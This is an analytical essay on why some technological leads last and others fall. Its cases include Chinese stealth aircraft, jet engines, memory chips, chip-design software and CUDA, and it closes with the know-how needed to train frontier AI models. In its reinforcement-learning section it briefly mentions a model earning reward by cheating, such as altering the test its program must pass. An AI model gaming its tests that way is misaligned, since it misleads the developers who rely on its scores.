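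Copying saved China little time, since the J-20 and the F-22 each took about 20 years to develop. They compare cost estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 with $143 million for an F-22. That is a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, more than the 14 to 20 per cent they state, and lower Chinese wages could account for some of it. Japan did worse with an older design. After decades of working with American arms makers, it developed the F-2 from the F-16, but the F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

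### Farley's objections

Robert Farley, an American political scientist, found the argument strong for stealth but doubted the comparison with Dreadnought. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he wrote that Dreadnought mostly recombined existing technologies and that Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun ship first. He suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern counterpart, since they also recombine existing parts, and China has mastered them more fully than stealth. He added that countries often get technology through the arms trade, or fail to get it because of export controls and patents. He thought the spread of missiles and even nuclear weapons depends largely on whether governments choose to spend the resources.

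The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that their theory concerns change over 150 years, and that Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day. Some of Dreadnought's technology was very new, and the Royal Navy did not settle on a modern fire-control system until 1913. The F-22, by contrast, built on the F-117's stealth and on engine technology from the 1970s.

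That is a good answer to the charge that Dreadnought was unusually easy to copy, but it does not address the point about legal barriers. In the Gillis' own account, a British company set up a turbine factory in Germany, whereas no American company could have made F-22 engines in China. Two cases a century apart differ in so many ways that complexity can't be the whole explanation.

Farley also observed that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis answered that second place may be worth little when tiny flaws can reveal an aircraft. They also stressed that stealth had spread slowly, even though a Soviet physicist had published in 1962 an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections.

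Since then, China has made stealth fighters in large numbers. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) cites estimates of about 50 J-20s at the end of 2019 and about 500 by mid-2026. The 2026 figure may be too high. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, estimated that around 300 were in service in late 2025 and that China was making about 120 a year, though it thought many finished aircraft were awaiting delivery. The United States has 185 F-22s and stopped making them in 2011. China has also launched another stealth fighter, the J-35, from an aircraft carrier. Previously, only the United States had a carrier-based stealth fighter (Balestrieri, 2026, *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*).

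In 2019 the Gillis described China as struggling to match even Russia's older fighters. RUSI has since found, according to Flight International, that China is building "a clear technical lead over Russia" in most aspects of combat aircraft. So China has mastered regular production of stealth aircraft sooner than many readers of the Gillis would have expected. But production figures don't show whether a J-20 is as hard to detect as an F-22, and the latest J-20s still fly with interim engines. Twelve years is also slow, and the Gillis had claimed only that copying would be slow and expensive.

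### Know-how in communities

The Gillis locate know-how mainly inside companies. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, puts more weight on the communities around them. *The Definition of Technology Matters for Tech Policy and Growth* (2018) summarises his essay *How Technology Grows*, which divides technology into tools, explicit instructions and process knowledge, his term for tacit know-how. In a kitchen, these are the pots and stove, the recipe, and the cook's experience.

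Wang's main example is Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry. *Process knowledge is crucial to economic development* quotes his description of it as a "community of engineering practice". An engineer there may work at an iPhone plant one year and a rival phone maker the next, then start a drone company. DJI, a Shenzhen drone maker, now has more than 70 per cent of the world market for commercial drones, according to Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom*. Foreign companies that moved their assembly to China thus gave local engineers years of practice they could use elsewhere.

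On this view, a country that closes its factories loses know-how even if it keeps the patents. Machine tools are a good example. Girishankar (2026) reports in *Tech Edge* that the United States has lost its historical advantages in them. Europe and Japan lead at the high end because they have dense networks of suppliers and continuous vocational training, and China has not broken into that market.

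Wang's account explains why tacit know-how can help China in one industry and hold it back in another. It may also help explain China's trouble with jet engines, because an engineer who leaves the state engine company has few rival engine makers to join. But it doesn't explain how China got started in solar panels, because a community grows out of an industry as well as supporting it, and China had hardly any solar industry in 2000.

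### Leads that fell

The table gives dates for five industries in which Chinese companies closed much or all of the gap, and for an early jet engine that the Soviet Union copied.

| Technology | Follower's start | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce Nene engine | Soviet Union receives engines, 1947 | Soviet copy in production, 1948 |
| High-speed trains | Technology contracts, 2004 | Faster Chinese derivatives in service, 2010 |
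| Solar panels | Suntech founded, 2001 | China the largest maker of cells by 2008 |
| Electric-car batteries | CATL founded, 2011 | CATL the largest maker, 2017 |
| Flash memory | YMTC founded, 2016 | 232-layer chips on sale, 2022, months after the leader |
| DRAM | CXMT founded, 2016 | DDR5 chips on sale by early 2025, about four years behind |

Britain agreed in 1946 to sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, which received about 25 Rolls-Royce Nenes. By the end of 1948 a Soviet factory was making a copy for the MiG-15 fighter. Pratt & Whitney, which had a licence and Rolls-Royce's help, delivered its first Nenes that same year, so the lack of a licence and help delayed the Soviet engineers little. The Nene was a simple engine. It compressed air only about fourfold, for an ideal efficiency of 33 per cent, and its solid metal turbine blades had no cooling channels. Soviet metallurgists had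 to match a British nickel alloy, but they had samples to analyse.

The Spey, designed less than 20 years later, took China over 30 years to put into regular production. This contrast supports both the Gillis' claim that engines became harder to copy and Farley's point about the arms trade. The Soviet air force, unlike China's, also badly wanted the engine.

In high-speed rail, China had a strong bargaining position because its railway ministry was the only buyer in a huge market. In 2004 the ministry made foreign companies share technology in return for orders. Kawasaki's contract covered 60 trains. Kawasaki built three in Japan and sent six as kits, and a factory in Qingdao made the other 51. The Spey contract, by comparison, had provided for just ten engines. The first of the trains entered service in 2007, and Chinese engineers then developed faster ones from them. Kawasaki complained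 that the new trains were mostly its own design. In 2017 China introduced the Fuxing, which was much more clearly a Chinese design.

Solar panels needed less foreign cooperation. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in a leading Australian laboratory, founded Suntech in 2001. Chinese companies bought whole production lines from Western suppliers, who also showed them how to run the machines. German subsidies created a market for the panels. China now has over 80 per cent of the world's solar manufacturing capacity, according to Asialink.

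Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991. CATL grew out of ATL, which began in 1999 by making small batteries for electronics under an American licence. According to ATL's founder, these batteries swelled after repeated charging until his engineers changed the electrolyte. Like SMIC's licence from IBM, ATL's was incomplete, but ATL could find the fault by charging more batteries. CATL later benefited from Chinese subsidies that excluded cars with Korean or Japanese batteries, so its market share in 2017 overstates its technical position then.

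Memory is the most useful comparison with SMIC. YMTC began volume production of 64-layer flash memory in 2019, about two and a half years after Samsung. By late 2022 its 232-layer chips had appeared in a product only months after those of the American company Micron, though one product is weak evidence of large-scale production. CXMT, which makes DRAM, has not closed its gap in the same way. When it began selling chips in 2019, its process was over three years behind Samsung's, and its lag since then has been much like SMIC's before the export controls. Kennedy, in *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts*, notes recent Chinese progress in memory but expects foreign companies to keep their lead in the most advanced chips.

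Complexity alone doesn't explain well why some leads lasted and others didn't. Chinese companies caught up in high-speed trains, which have tens of thousands of parts, and in flash memory, which takes hundreds of delicate steps to make. Yet the lead in turbine blades has lasted, even though each blade is a single piece of metal.

### Seven conditions that help a follower

The cases differ in seven other ways that could explain why some leads fell quickly.

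| Condition | Case where it held | Case where it did not | Is it about tacit know-how? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product reveals how it was made | Nene engine | Single-crystal turbine blades | Yes, along with secrecy |
| A trial soon shows its result | Solar cells | Airliner engines | Yes, it sets the pace of learning |
| Small errors do little harm | Flash memory | Stealth aircraft | Partly |
| One team holds the know-how | Early solar companies | EUV lithography machines | Yes |
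| A lower-end market lets followers learn | Batteries | Airliner engines | No, it is about demand |
| The tools are for sale | Solar panels | 5 nm chips | No, it is about access |
| The frontier moves slowly | High-speed trains | Processor chips | No |

Soviet engineers could take a Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine apart and see how to machine most of its pieces. Laboratories have measured the layers of SMIC's chips just as closely, but the measurements don't show which gas pressures and timings produced those layers. Some of these settings are written down but kept secret.

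The length of a trial matters because people acquire tacit know-how mostly by trying things. A factory can test a solar cell with a flash of light in about a second. A battery on a test bench, charged four times a day, takes a little over eight months to go through 1,000 charges. Suppose a team needs 30 rounds of trial and error, one after another, to fix a process. It would finish in a month if each round took a day, but in seven and a half years if each took three months, as a wafer does. In practice, chipmakers shorten the wait by overlapping experiments and testing wafers partway through. An engine maker can do much less to shorten the wait for faults that appear after 10,000 hours.

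A solar panel that produces 1 per cent less power can sell at a small discount. Flash memory normally ships with some faulty blocks, which a controller bypasses. But Gilli and Gilli report that on a stealth aircraft, three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the whole design. Physics sets these tolerances, and they determine how much practice a team needs before its product is worth anything.

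Followers can acquire know-how through hiring more easily when a small group holds it. Kennedy attributes the rapid rise of Chinese drug companies mainly to people who studied and worked in the West, then returned to lead start-ups. No such group could bring back the ability to build an EUV machine, because ASML depends on thousands of suppliers.

A lower-end market lets a company earn money while it learns. CATL's founders learned on batteries for music players, where a mediocre battery was only a nuisance, before they supplied cars. Jet engine makers can't start this way with airlines, which can't buy uncertified engines. China's own airliner, the C919, won't provide much practice soon either. Kennedy reports that its maker delivered 15 in 2025 against an original target of 75, and 15 aircraft need only 30 engines, plus spares.

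Access to tools depends on governments and suppliers. Chinese solar companies could buy complete production lines, and YMTC could buy the world's best etching and deposition machines until the export controls of October 2022. YMTC also didn't need EUV, because flash makers increase capacity by stacking more layers.

A follower has more time to catch up when the frontier moves slowly. In the simple model of a leader and a follower, the gap closes entirely if the leader slows to the follower's speed. The top speed of trains in regular service rose only from 300 km/h in 1989 to 350 km/h in 2008, when China reached it. Processor makers, by contrast, introduce a new generation every two or three years. But a slow frontier is not enough for a follower to catch up. Fighter engines also improve slowly, with the American F110 and F119 entering service about 20 years apart, and China is more than two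 decades behind in them.

These cases can't show how much each condition matters. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, but this comparison uses about a dozen cases, all with outcomes known in advance. Worse, the conditions tend to occur together. Solar panels meet nearly all of them and airliner engines almost none, so several explanations fit each result equally well.

The two memory makers, YMTC and CXMT, are a better test because both started in 2016 with state money and imported machines. Only YMTC nearly caught up. CXMT had to keep shrinking its circuits, while YMTC could add layers. This suggests that fine tolerances matter a great deal, though YMTC may simply have had better engineers.

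## How software spreads, and the software that has not

Software meets most of the seven conditions that help a follower catch up. Programmers can run a rival's product on their own computers, test an imitation in minutes and get the tools they need cheaply or free. Most kinds of software have therefore spread much faster than chips or jet engines. But in a few kinds, the same companies have led for decades, so frontier AI won't necessarily spread quickly just because it is software.

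### Why programs are easy to copy

A program can be copied exactly, at almost no cost, and a programmer can check that every bit of the copy is the same. Software also has no equivalent of yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Intel, by contrast, had to match the lengths of pipes to reproduce a chip process in a second building.

The source code is also a complete recipe. A program called a compiler follows it exactly to produce machine instructions, and the result doesn't depend on the skill of the person running the compiler. Customers usually receive only these machine instructions, called the binary. Unlike a turbine blade, which contains no instructions for casting another, the binary still contains every instruction, though it is hard to read.

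Software tests are also quick. If each test takes five minutes, a programmer can finish 30 rounds of trial and error in two and a half hours, while the same number could take a chipmaker years. The tools are general-purpose, so a programmer can use the same laptop and compiler to write a game or a payroll system.

Source code, however, leaves out why its programmers designed it as they did. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave an example in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). One team gave another its compiler, with full documentation and personal advice, so that the second team could extend it. The second team had a perfect copy, and the documentation discussed at length how to extend the compiler properly, but the team repeatedly proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The original team saw the problem at once. Naur concluded that programmers cannot fully write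 down their understanding of a program.

### Copies, equivalents and businesses

A copy of a program can spread in seconds, but the ability to write an equivalent spreads more slowly, and the business around a program may hardly spread at all.

IBM introduced its personal computer in August 1981. To run the same software, rivals' computers needed an equivalent of its BIOS, a small program that connects the hardware to the operating system. IBM had printed the source code in a manual, but copyright law prevented anyone else from selling it. Columbia Data Products brought out a compatible computer in June 1982, ten months after IBM's. Compaq, which followed in November, had one group of engineers describe what IBM's program did and another, who had not seen the code, write a new one. IBM eventually lost control of the market for these computers.

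Open-source programmers, who publish their code for anyone to use, can be faster still. From 2002 the developers of the Linux operating system tracked their changes with BitKeeper, a commercial program. In April 2005 its owner withdrew the free version. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, began writing a replacement called Git on 3 April, and by 16 June it was managing a release of Linux. He had used BitKeeper for three years, so he knew what he wanted. Git later took most of the market.

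Large systems take longer to spread. In 2003 Google's programmers wrote MapReduce, which splits a computation across thousands of machines, and published the method in December 2004. Outsiders had an open-source version working within about a year. But Yahoo did not run its search index on that version, Hadoop, in production at full scale until February 2008, about five years after Google wrote MapReduce. By 2010 Google had replaced MapReduce in its own search index with a newer system.

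An equivalent program doesn't always win customers. A free alternative to Microsoft Office that opens most Office files has existed since 2002. Microsoft still sells Office to most large companies, whose staff know it and whose spreadsheets depend on details of how it works.

### Chip-design software

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a description of what a chip should do into the exact shapes that a foundry prints. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor Graphics, which Siemens bought in 2017) have dominated the market for over two decades. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85 per cent. *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (TrendForce, 2025) gives 74 per cent for 2024, probably because it defines the market differently.

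A flagship chip has 50 to 200 billion transistors, and at 3 nm a foundry imposes more than 25,000 rules on the layout. One program turns the engineers' code into logic gates, and another places the gates and routes the wires between them. Other programs predict whether signals will arrive on time and check the layout against the foundry's rules. Each program works on the output of the one before, so a designer who replaces one has to repeat every later step.

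EDA software also lacks the quick test that most software has. A developer can compare a new program's predictions with an established program's in minutes, but only a manufactured chip shows whether the predictions are right. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, a mistake that reaches the factory costs $50 million to $100 million at the most advanced processes and delays the product by six to twelve months. Few customers will take that risk to save on a licence.

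The suppliers' strongest protection is probably their link with foundries. A program that predicts timing needs data on how fast a transistor switches and how much each wire slows a signal. Foundries measure this on test chips and put it into a process design kit, which they start developing with the EDA companies 24 months before production. TSMC, Samsung and Intel also require customers to check their layouts with Siemens's program Calibre. A rival that reproduced all of Calibre's functions would still lack the data for the next process. *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?* (Kleinhans, 2022) suggests that foundries may prefer few suppliers because cooperating with them takes so much work.

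Habit and pricing also protect the suppliers. Engineers dislike learning a complex program from scratch, and large customers buy bundles that make a rival's single tool look expensive. Over 95 per cent of customers renew each year. Many who announce that they are trying a competitor accept a discount of 15 to 25 per cent from their existing supplier and never finish the trial.

The importance of unwritten know-how is harder to judge. In the late 1980s Mentor, then the largest EDA company, decided to rewrite all its software from scratch. The new version came out in 1992, years late, and was slow and full of bugs. By then Cadence had overtaken Mentor. Mentor had its own source code and could ask its own programmers, yet it could not easily reproduce what it already had. Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that no start-up can succeed by starting from zero, but that is a lot to infer from one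 project, which may have been badly managed. Cadence launched a new program for placing and routing in 2015 and took 10 to 15 percentage points of market share from Synopsys within five years, so an experienced company with good links to foundries can evidently catch up in one kind of tool.

### How far Chinese design tools have come

China came close to having a competitive product in 1993. Western export controls had kept it from buying the latest EDA software, so in 1986 the government brought together more than 200 experts from 17 organisations to write their own. The result, Panda, had 28 tools and 1.8 million lines of code, and Chinese engineers used it to design almost 200 chips. *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (吴 and 胡, 2025), an analysis for a Chinese brokerage, puts Panda about five years behind foreign software at the time.

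After the embargo ended in 1994, Cadence and Synopsys entered the Chinese market with low prices and free copies, and Chinese development stalled for about 15 years. China had shown that it could write a near-equivalent, but it didn't keep up with later versions once customers had something better to buy.

The foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese market has since begun to fall. Stewart Randall, a consultant writing in TechNode (2025), put the big three's share at over 90 per cent in 2019 and around 80 per cent in 2025. The brokerage put it at 82.5 per cent for 2024, counting Ansys, which Synopsys later bought, and put the share of Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, at 5.9 per cent. Chinese companies together had at most about 14 per cent, which is consistent with TrendForce's estimate of over 10 per cent.

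The brokerage also reproduces figures on what Chinese tools can do. They come from an article whose lead author, Liu Weiping, is Empyrean's chairman.

| Kind of tool | Share of needs that mature Chinese products cover | Processes supported |
|---|---|---|
| Analog, memory and other custom circuits | 100% | 14 nm; some tools 7 or 5 nm |
| Digital circuits | 80% | 14 nm; some tools 7 nm |
| Chip manufacturing | 70% | No figure |
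| Packaging | 60% | No figure |

Coverage measures only whether a tool exists, so a tool can count even if no one would choose it. In October 2026 Liu Weiping of Huada Jiutian said that the overall coverage of Chinese chip-design tools had risen from under 30 per cent to 85 per cent, but that the industry still couldn't support the whole chain of design and manufacturing (东方财富网's *华大九天刘伟平：国产EDA工具覆盖率已提升到85%* (2026)).

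The area where Chinese companies offer a complete set of design tools is analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. This is surprising because Kundojjala and colleagues say that Cadence's analog program, Virtuoso, embeds four decades of "tribal knowledge" that better algorithms cannot replace. If such unwritten know-how were the main barrier, Chinese companies should be furthest behind in analog tools. The likely reason they are not is that most analog chips use older processes, for which Chinese foundries can supply the data. Still, Kundojjala and colleagues know of no major customer that has abandoned Virtuoso.

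China's lag in design software for digital chips is at least as long as its lag in manufacturing. TrendForce reports that Huawei and local companies had built and validated tools for 14 nm chips by 2023. TSMC had been making 16 nm chips since mid-2015, so foreign tools for that generation were by then at least seven and a half years old. SMIC's manufacturing lag at 14 nm was only about four and a half years, because it and its customers could use imported software. By 2022 China's ten leading universities in the field were publishing more EDA papers than America's, so published science was not the obstacle.

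Randall argues that developers can't perfect these tools in a laboratory, because customers have to run into the bugs first. Chinese developers had few such customers until the United States started cutting Chinese companies off from foreign tools. Huawei lost access around 2019. On 29 May 2025 Synopsys (2025) announced that it had received a US government letter restricting exports to China as a whole. Customers could keep using the programs they had licensed but could no longer count on the updates they would need for each new process. Washington lifted the restrictions on 2 July. According to The Wire China, the ban had by then helped domestic developers.

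In November 2026 Huawei said it had linked several Chinese companies' chip-design tools into a working chain and tested it on a real chip project. The head of one of those companies called it the industry's first success of this kind, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The report doesn't specify which process the chip used or how well it worked. Huawei's Kirin 9030 hints at the remaining difficulties. It uses a single set of standard cells, whereas TSMC offers separate compact and fast sets, and the STEEL Team and colleagues attribute this partly to China's limited design software.

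Chinese suppliers are also small. Empyrean's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 566 million yuan, about $85 million. It spent 73 per cent of that on research and made a loss (证券时报 (2026), *EDA龙头业绩出炉*). Synopsys took in $2.48 billion in a single quarter (Chang (2026), *Synopsys lifts 3QFY26 sales, raises full-year outlook*). It spends roughly 20 times as much on research as Empyrean. Empyrean is buying smaller companies, as its American rivals did, to fill gaps in its tools, including verification and the placing and routing of gates (Li (2026), *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*).

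Kleinhans predicted in 2022 that China would soon have alternatives for particular steps but no full rival to the big three before 2030. So far he has been right, but one of his reasons has weakened. He expected export controls to hold Chinese foundries above 14 nm, which would leave Chinese EDA companies dependent on TSMC or Samsung for data on newer processes. SMIC now makes 7 nm chips, so those companies have a domestic partner.

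### Nvidia's CUDA

CUDA is the software programmers use to run AI and other heavy computations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Nvidia released it in 2007 and gives it away, so a rival gains nothing by stealing a copy. Nvidia makes its money by selling the chips, and CUDA officially runs only on Nvidia's.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics chips, introduced an equivalent to CUDA called ROCm in 2016, with a tool that converts much CUDA code automatically. But AMD sold only a little over $5 billion worth of AI chips for data centres in 2024, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue over roughly the same period was $115 billion. CUDA explains only part of that difference, because Nvidia's chips and networking were also better for many purposes.

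Foundry data hardly matter here, since anyone who buys a chip can time a program on it. Nvidia's programmers have the advantage of working with its chip designers before a new chip exists. They also have to tune each routine to the chip. A programmer can write a correct matrix multiplication in an afternoon, but it may run at a fraction of the possible speed until someone arranges the data to suit the chip's memory. This skill is rare, but people outside Nvidia can learn it. In the mid-2010s an outsider, Scott Gray, worked out the undocumented instructions of one Nvidia chip and wrote a matrix multiplication slightly faster than Nvidia's own. A competitor has to do this for thousands of routines and repeat the work for each new chip.

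Users' habits probably protect CUDA more. Programmers learned on it, most published AI code works on it first, and its many users find the bugs. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN, and in August 2025 the company announced that it would publish CANN's source code to attract developers. Li (2026), in *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion*, still counts control of an ecosystem like CUDA's among China's weaknesses, along with chip architecture and senior talent.

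The largest customers can do without CUDA. Google trains its AI models on chips it designed, using its own software. A company that spends billions on computing can afford engineers to rewrite its code, but a university laboratory usually can't. CUDA is therefore a weaker barrier to a well-funded AI developer than one would guess from Nvidia's market share.

### What "like software" can mean

People who call a technology "like software" may mean that anyone who has a copy can use it, which is as true of chip-design programs as it is of Git. They may also mean that a competent rival can soon write an equivalent, which was true of IBM's BIOS but not of the programs used to design digital chips.

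The difference depends largely on where the software has to be tested. Torvalds could learn everything he needed to know about Git on his own computer. An EDA company has to check its predictions against chips from a foundry that may not want to cooperate, and repeat this for every process. A thief who took all of Synopsys's source code in 2026 would have excellent tools for today's processes, but without new data from TSMC those tools would gradually become obsolete.

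We can therefore expect copies of a technology that is "like software" to spread fast, but the label is a poor guide to who can make the next version. A trained AI model is also a file, and anyone who obtains its weights can run it. Whether they could also train its successor depends on how long the tests take, how much they cost, and how much of what the developer learned from them is in the file.

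## What know-how a frontier training run needs

A frontier model's weights contain no instructions for training its successor. To train the successor, a developer has to collect and clean data, settle the design with small trials, and run an enormous computation for weeks. The developer then trains the model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and tests how well it performs.

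Much of this know-how is public. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its V3 model in detail in December 2024, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, did the same for Kimi K2 in July 2025. In November 2025 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) went further with Olmo 3, releasing the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The leading American companies publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out even the model's size. So outsiders have to infer what these companies know, mostly from what more open developers have found difficult.

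| Step | Published | Secret, but short enough to write down | Seems to need experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering programs and datasets of trillions of words | The leaders' filters and proportions | Guessing which data deserve a trial |
| Small trials | Designs, settings and formulas for extrapolation | The leaders' own measurements and failed ideas | Judging which small gains will survive at full size |
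| Pretraining | Software for thousands of chips, cures for instability | Settings of the newest models | Diagnosing faults that appear only at full size |
| Reinforcement learning | The main algorithms | Scoring rules and settings | Noticing that a model is exploiting the score |
| Evaluation | Public tests | Private tests and past results | Sensing that a model is worse than it should be |

### Data and small trials

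Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the longest stage for most models, the model goes through trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. Developers track its progress by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

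Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is the best public account of the work. Hugging Face hosts open AI models, and its engineers describe how they built SmolLM3, a small model with three billion weights. They found that the choice of data mattered more than the model's design, and that intuition was a poor guide to choosing data. Scientific papers, for example, can make a small model worse because they are so specialised and narrow in style. Other researchers had recommended that a quarter of the training data be computer code. When Hugging Face tried this, scores on English tests fell, so it settled on a tenth.

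The published advice was a useful starting point, but finding the right proportion for a different model required new trials. These trials produce a short list of percentages. The leading companies keep their lists secret, though Hugging Face has published its own.

A typical trial for SmolLM3 used a model a third of the final model's size and 45 billion tokens, about 0.4 per cent of the number used in the final run. It took a day and a half on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The engineers ran over 100 trials and tried to change only one thing at a time. They could safely drop a change that hurt a small model, but a change that helped needed a longer test, because the gain might vanish at full size.

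Small trials also let developers predict what a large run will achieve. If the recipe stays the same, the loss usually falls with the amount of computation, C, along a curve like this:

L(C) = E + kC^(−a)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation would remove. Suppose three trials, each with ten times the computation of the one before, reach losses of 3.000, 2.650 and 2.405. The second improvement is 70 per cent of the first. If each later improvement is also 70 per cent of the one before, E is 3.000 − 0.350/(1 − 0.7), or about 1.83, and a run with a thousand times the computation of the largest trial should reach a loss of 2.03. If the last trial had reached 2.415 instead, the same calculation would give 2.08, so an error of 0.01 in one small trial becomes an error of 0.05 in the forecast. Careless trials can therefore lead a company to pay for a disappointing model. The formula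 is public, but its three constants depend on the data and the design, so each team has to measure its own.

A newcomer can avoid many trials by copying a design that works. Moonshot started from the design of DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's first Qwen models started from Meta's Llama. "Starting from a proven foundation means inheriting all that accumulated knowledge," as Hugging Face put it. China got much less from its licence for the Spey jet engine, because drawings alone weren't enough to cast the blades, whereas a model's design comes as code that runs the same way for everyone.

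Published recipes still leave out some settings. Hugging Face's table of other developers' settings gives the spread of Kimi K2's initial random weights as "likely 0.006" because Moonshot didn't publish the number and the engineers had to guess. Another developer could test a few values in a week.

### The long run

In late 2021 Meta trained OPT-175B to match OpenAI's GPT-3, mostly using the settings in OpenAI's paper. Meta also released its engineers' logbook, which is still the best-known record of how a large run can go wrong. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models trained in Spain, notes that developers rarely release such complete logbooks.

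Meta's run used 992 Nvidia chips for about two months. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones, and that the team replaced over 100 machines. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run's 114-page logbook, calculates that training progressed only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

The learning itself also went wrong at times, when the loss suddenly shot up, or diverged. The engineers would then go back to a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. They learned to pick the checkpoint by watching two internal signals that tended to become abnormal before a divergence. They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but switched back when progress stalled. The finished model roughly matched GPT-3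 on 10 of 14 tests without worked examples, but did worse when the tests included examples.

Google had similar trouble with its PaLM model. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that the loss spiked about twenty times, and each time the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data. The skipped data caused no spikes when they trained on it from a different checkpoint. The engineers could fix the spikes but not explain them, much as the laser builders copied a short wire without knowing why it mattered.

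This part of the know-how did not stay tacit for long. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens without going back to an earlier checkpoint. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and published the rule that made this possible, which limits certain values inside the model before they grow out of control. Better number formats also removed one of the signals Meta's engineers had watched, so experience with it was no longer useful.

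Developers have automated much of the response to hardware failures too. *HLAT* (2024) reports that in an Amazon project, software that replaced faulty machines and restarted the run raised the share of time spent training from 78 to 99 per cent. *LLM360 K2* (2025), on an open model unrelated to Kimi, describes a simpler method, which was to keep four spare machines ready and save checkpoints often. The model's 480 training chips worked in step, so one broken chip stopped them all, and this happened almost every week. When China Telecom trained TeleChat2, it went four days on average between hardware failures, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025).

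Courses and manuals now cover these lessons. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches them to people who know supercomputers but have never trained a large model. Hugging Face's free "Ultra-Scale Playbook" is based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips (The Decoder, *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*).

But a manual based on 512 chips may not be enough for a run on 100,000. Meta's run restarted about every 13 hours. With 100,000 chips and the same failure rate per chip, a run would fail every seven or eight minutes, probably before it had recovered from the previous failure. Chips and software have improved since 2021, but *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) still warns that "at scale, failure is the default". Very few companies have experience at the largest scale, and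 they have published little about it.

### Four surprises in one run

Hugging Face had already trained several models when it launched SmolLM3's final run on 384 chips, and its trials had gone well. The run still went wrong several times. Within hours it slowed down sharply because the storage system couldn't keep all the data ready. The engineers moved the data, but the slowdowns continued because the data-loading program built an index whose size depended on the planned length of the run. Short trials had never exposed this problem. After they replaced the program, the loss became noisy. They recognised the pattern because they had traced it a few years earlier to a fault in how an older program shuffled its data.

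The fourth problem was harder to see. After about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than its predecessor had at the same stage, although it had nearly twice as many weights. The model was too big for one chip, so the software had split it across two, and both halves had started from the same random numbers instead of different ones. Within a day of noticing the problem, the engineers found a fix that took a few lines of code, then restarted the run from the beginning.

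The loss curve had not shown the problem. The engineers noticed it only because they had kept checkpoints of the older model and could compare the two. A newcomer wouldn't have had those checkpoints, and might have spent a month training a mediocre model without knowing why. This is good evidence that experience matters, but the experience consisted largely of saved files, and Ai2 now publishes such checkpoints for Olmo 3. Anyone can also read about all four faults, so the next team has less to discover.

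The playbook can't so easily pass on skill at diagnosing new faults. It says that each new run "finds a fresh way to surprise you", even if you have trained a dozen models.

### Reinforcement learning and evaluation

A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers before they start reinforcement learning. In a common version, which DeepSeek published in 2024, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and a program scores each one. The training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

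advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. They also need scores that the model can't earn by cheating, for example by altering the test its program must pass.

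The formula is short, but Hugging Face warns that tiny mistakes in programming such methods can waste days of computing. It recommends free software in which others have already fixed such mistakes. The leading companies' collections of problems are harder to replace. They are secret rather than tacit, but they are so large that a follower that knew exactly what it wanted would still have to build thousands of problems.

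In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview in *Asterisk*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding said he "wouldn't be surprised" if this stage needed a lot of tacit engineering know-how that was hard to get from a paper. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences supply the score, to turn GPT-3 into something closer to ChatGPT. Ding had reviewed 26 language models from 2020 to 2022 and found no Chinese paper that used the method.

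This claim did badly as a prediction of a lasting barrier. Alibaba described its own use of the method about three months later. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with answers a program can check. According to Hugging Face, reinforcement learning really caught on among open developers only after R1. In under two years, Chinese researchers went from apparently lacking the technique to teaching others a newer form of it. Ding may still have been right that the work is fiddly, but if so, Chinese engineers acquired the know-how quickly.

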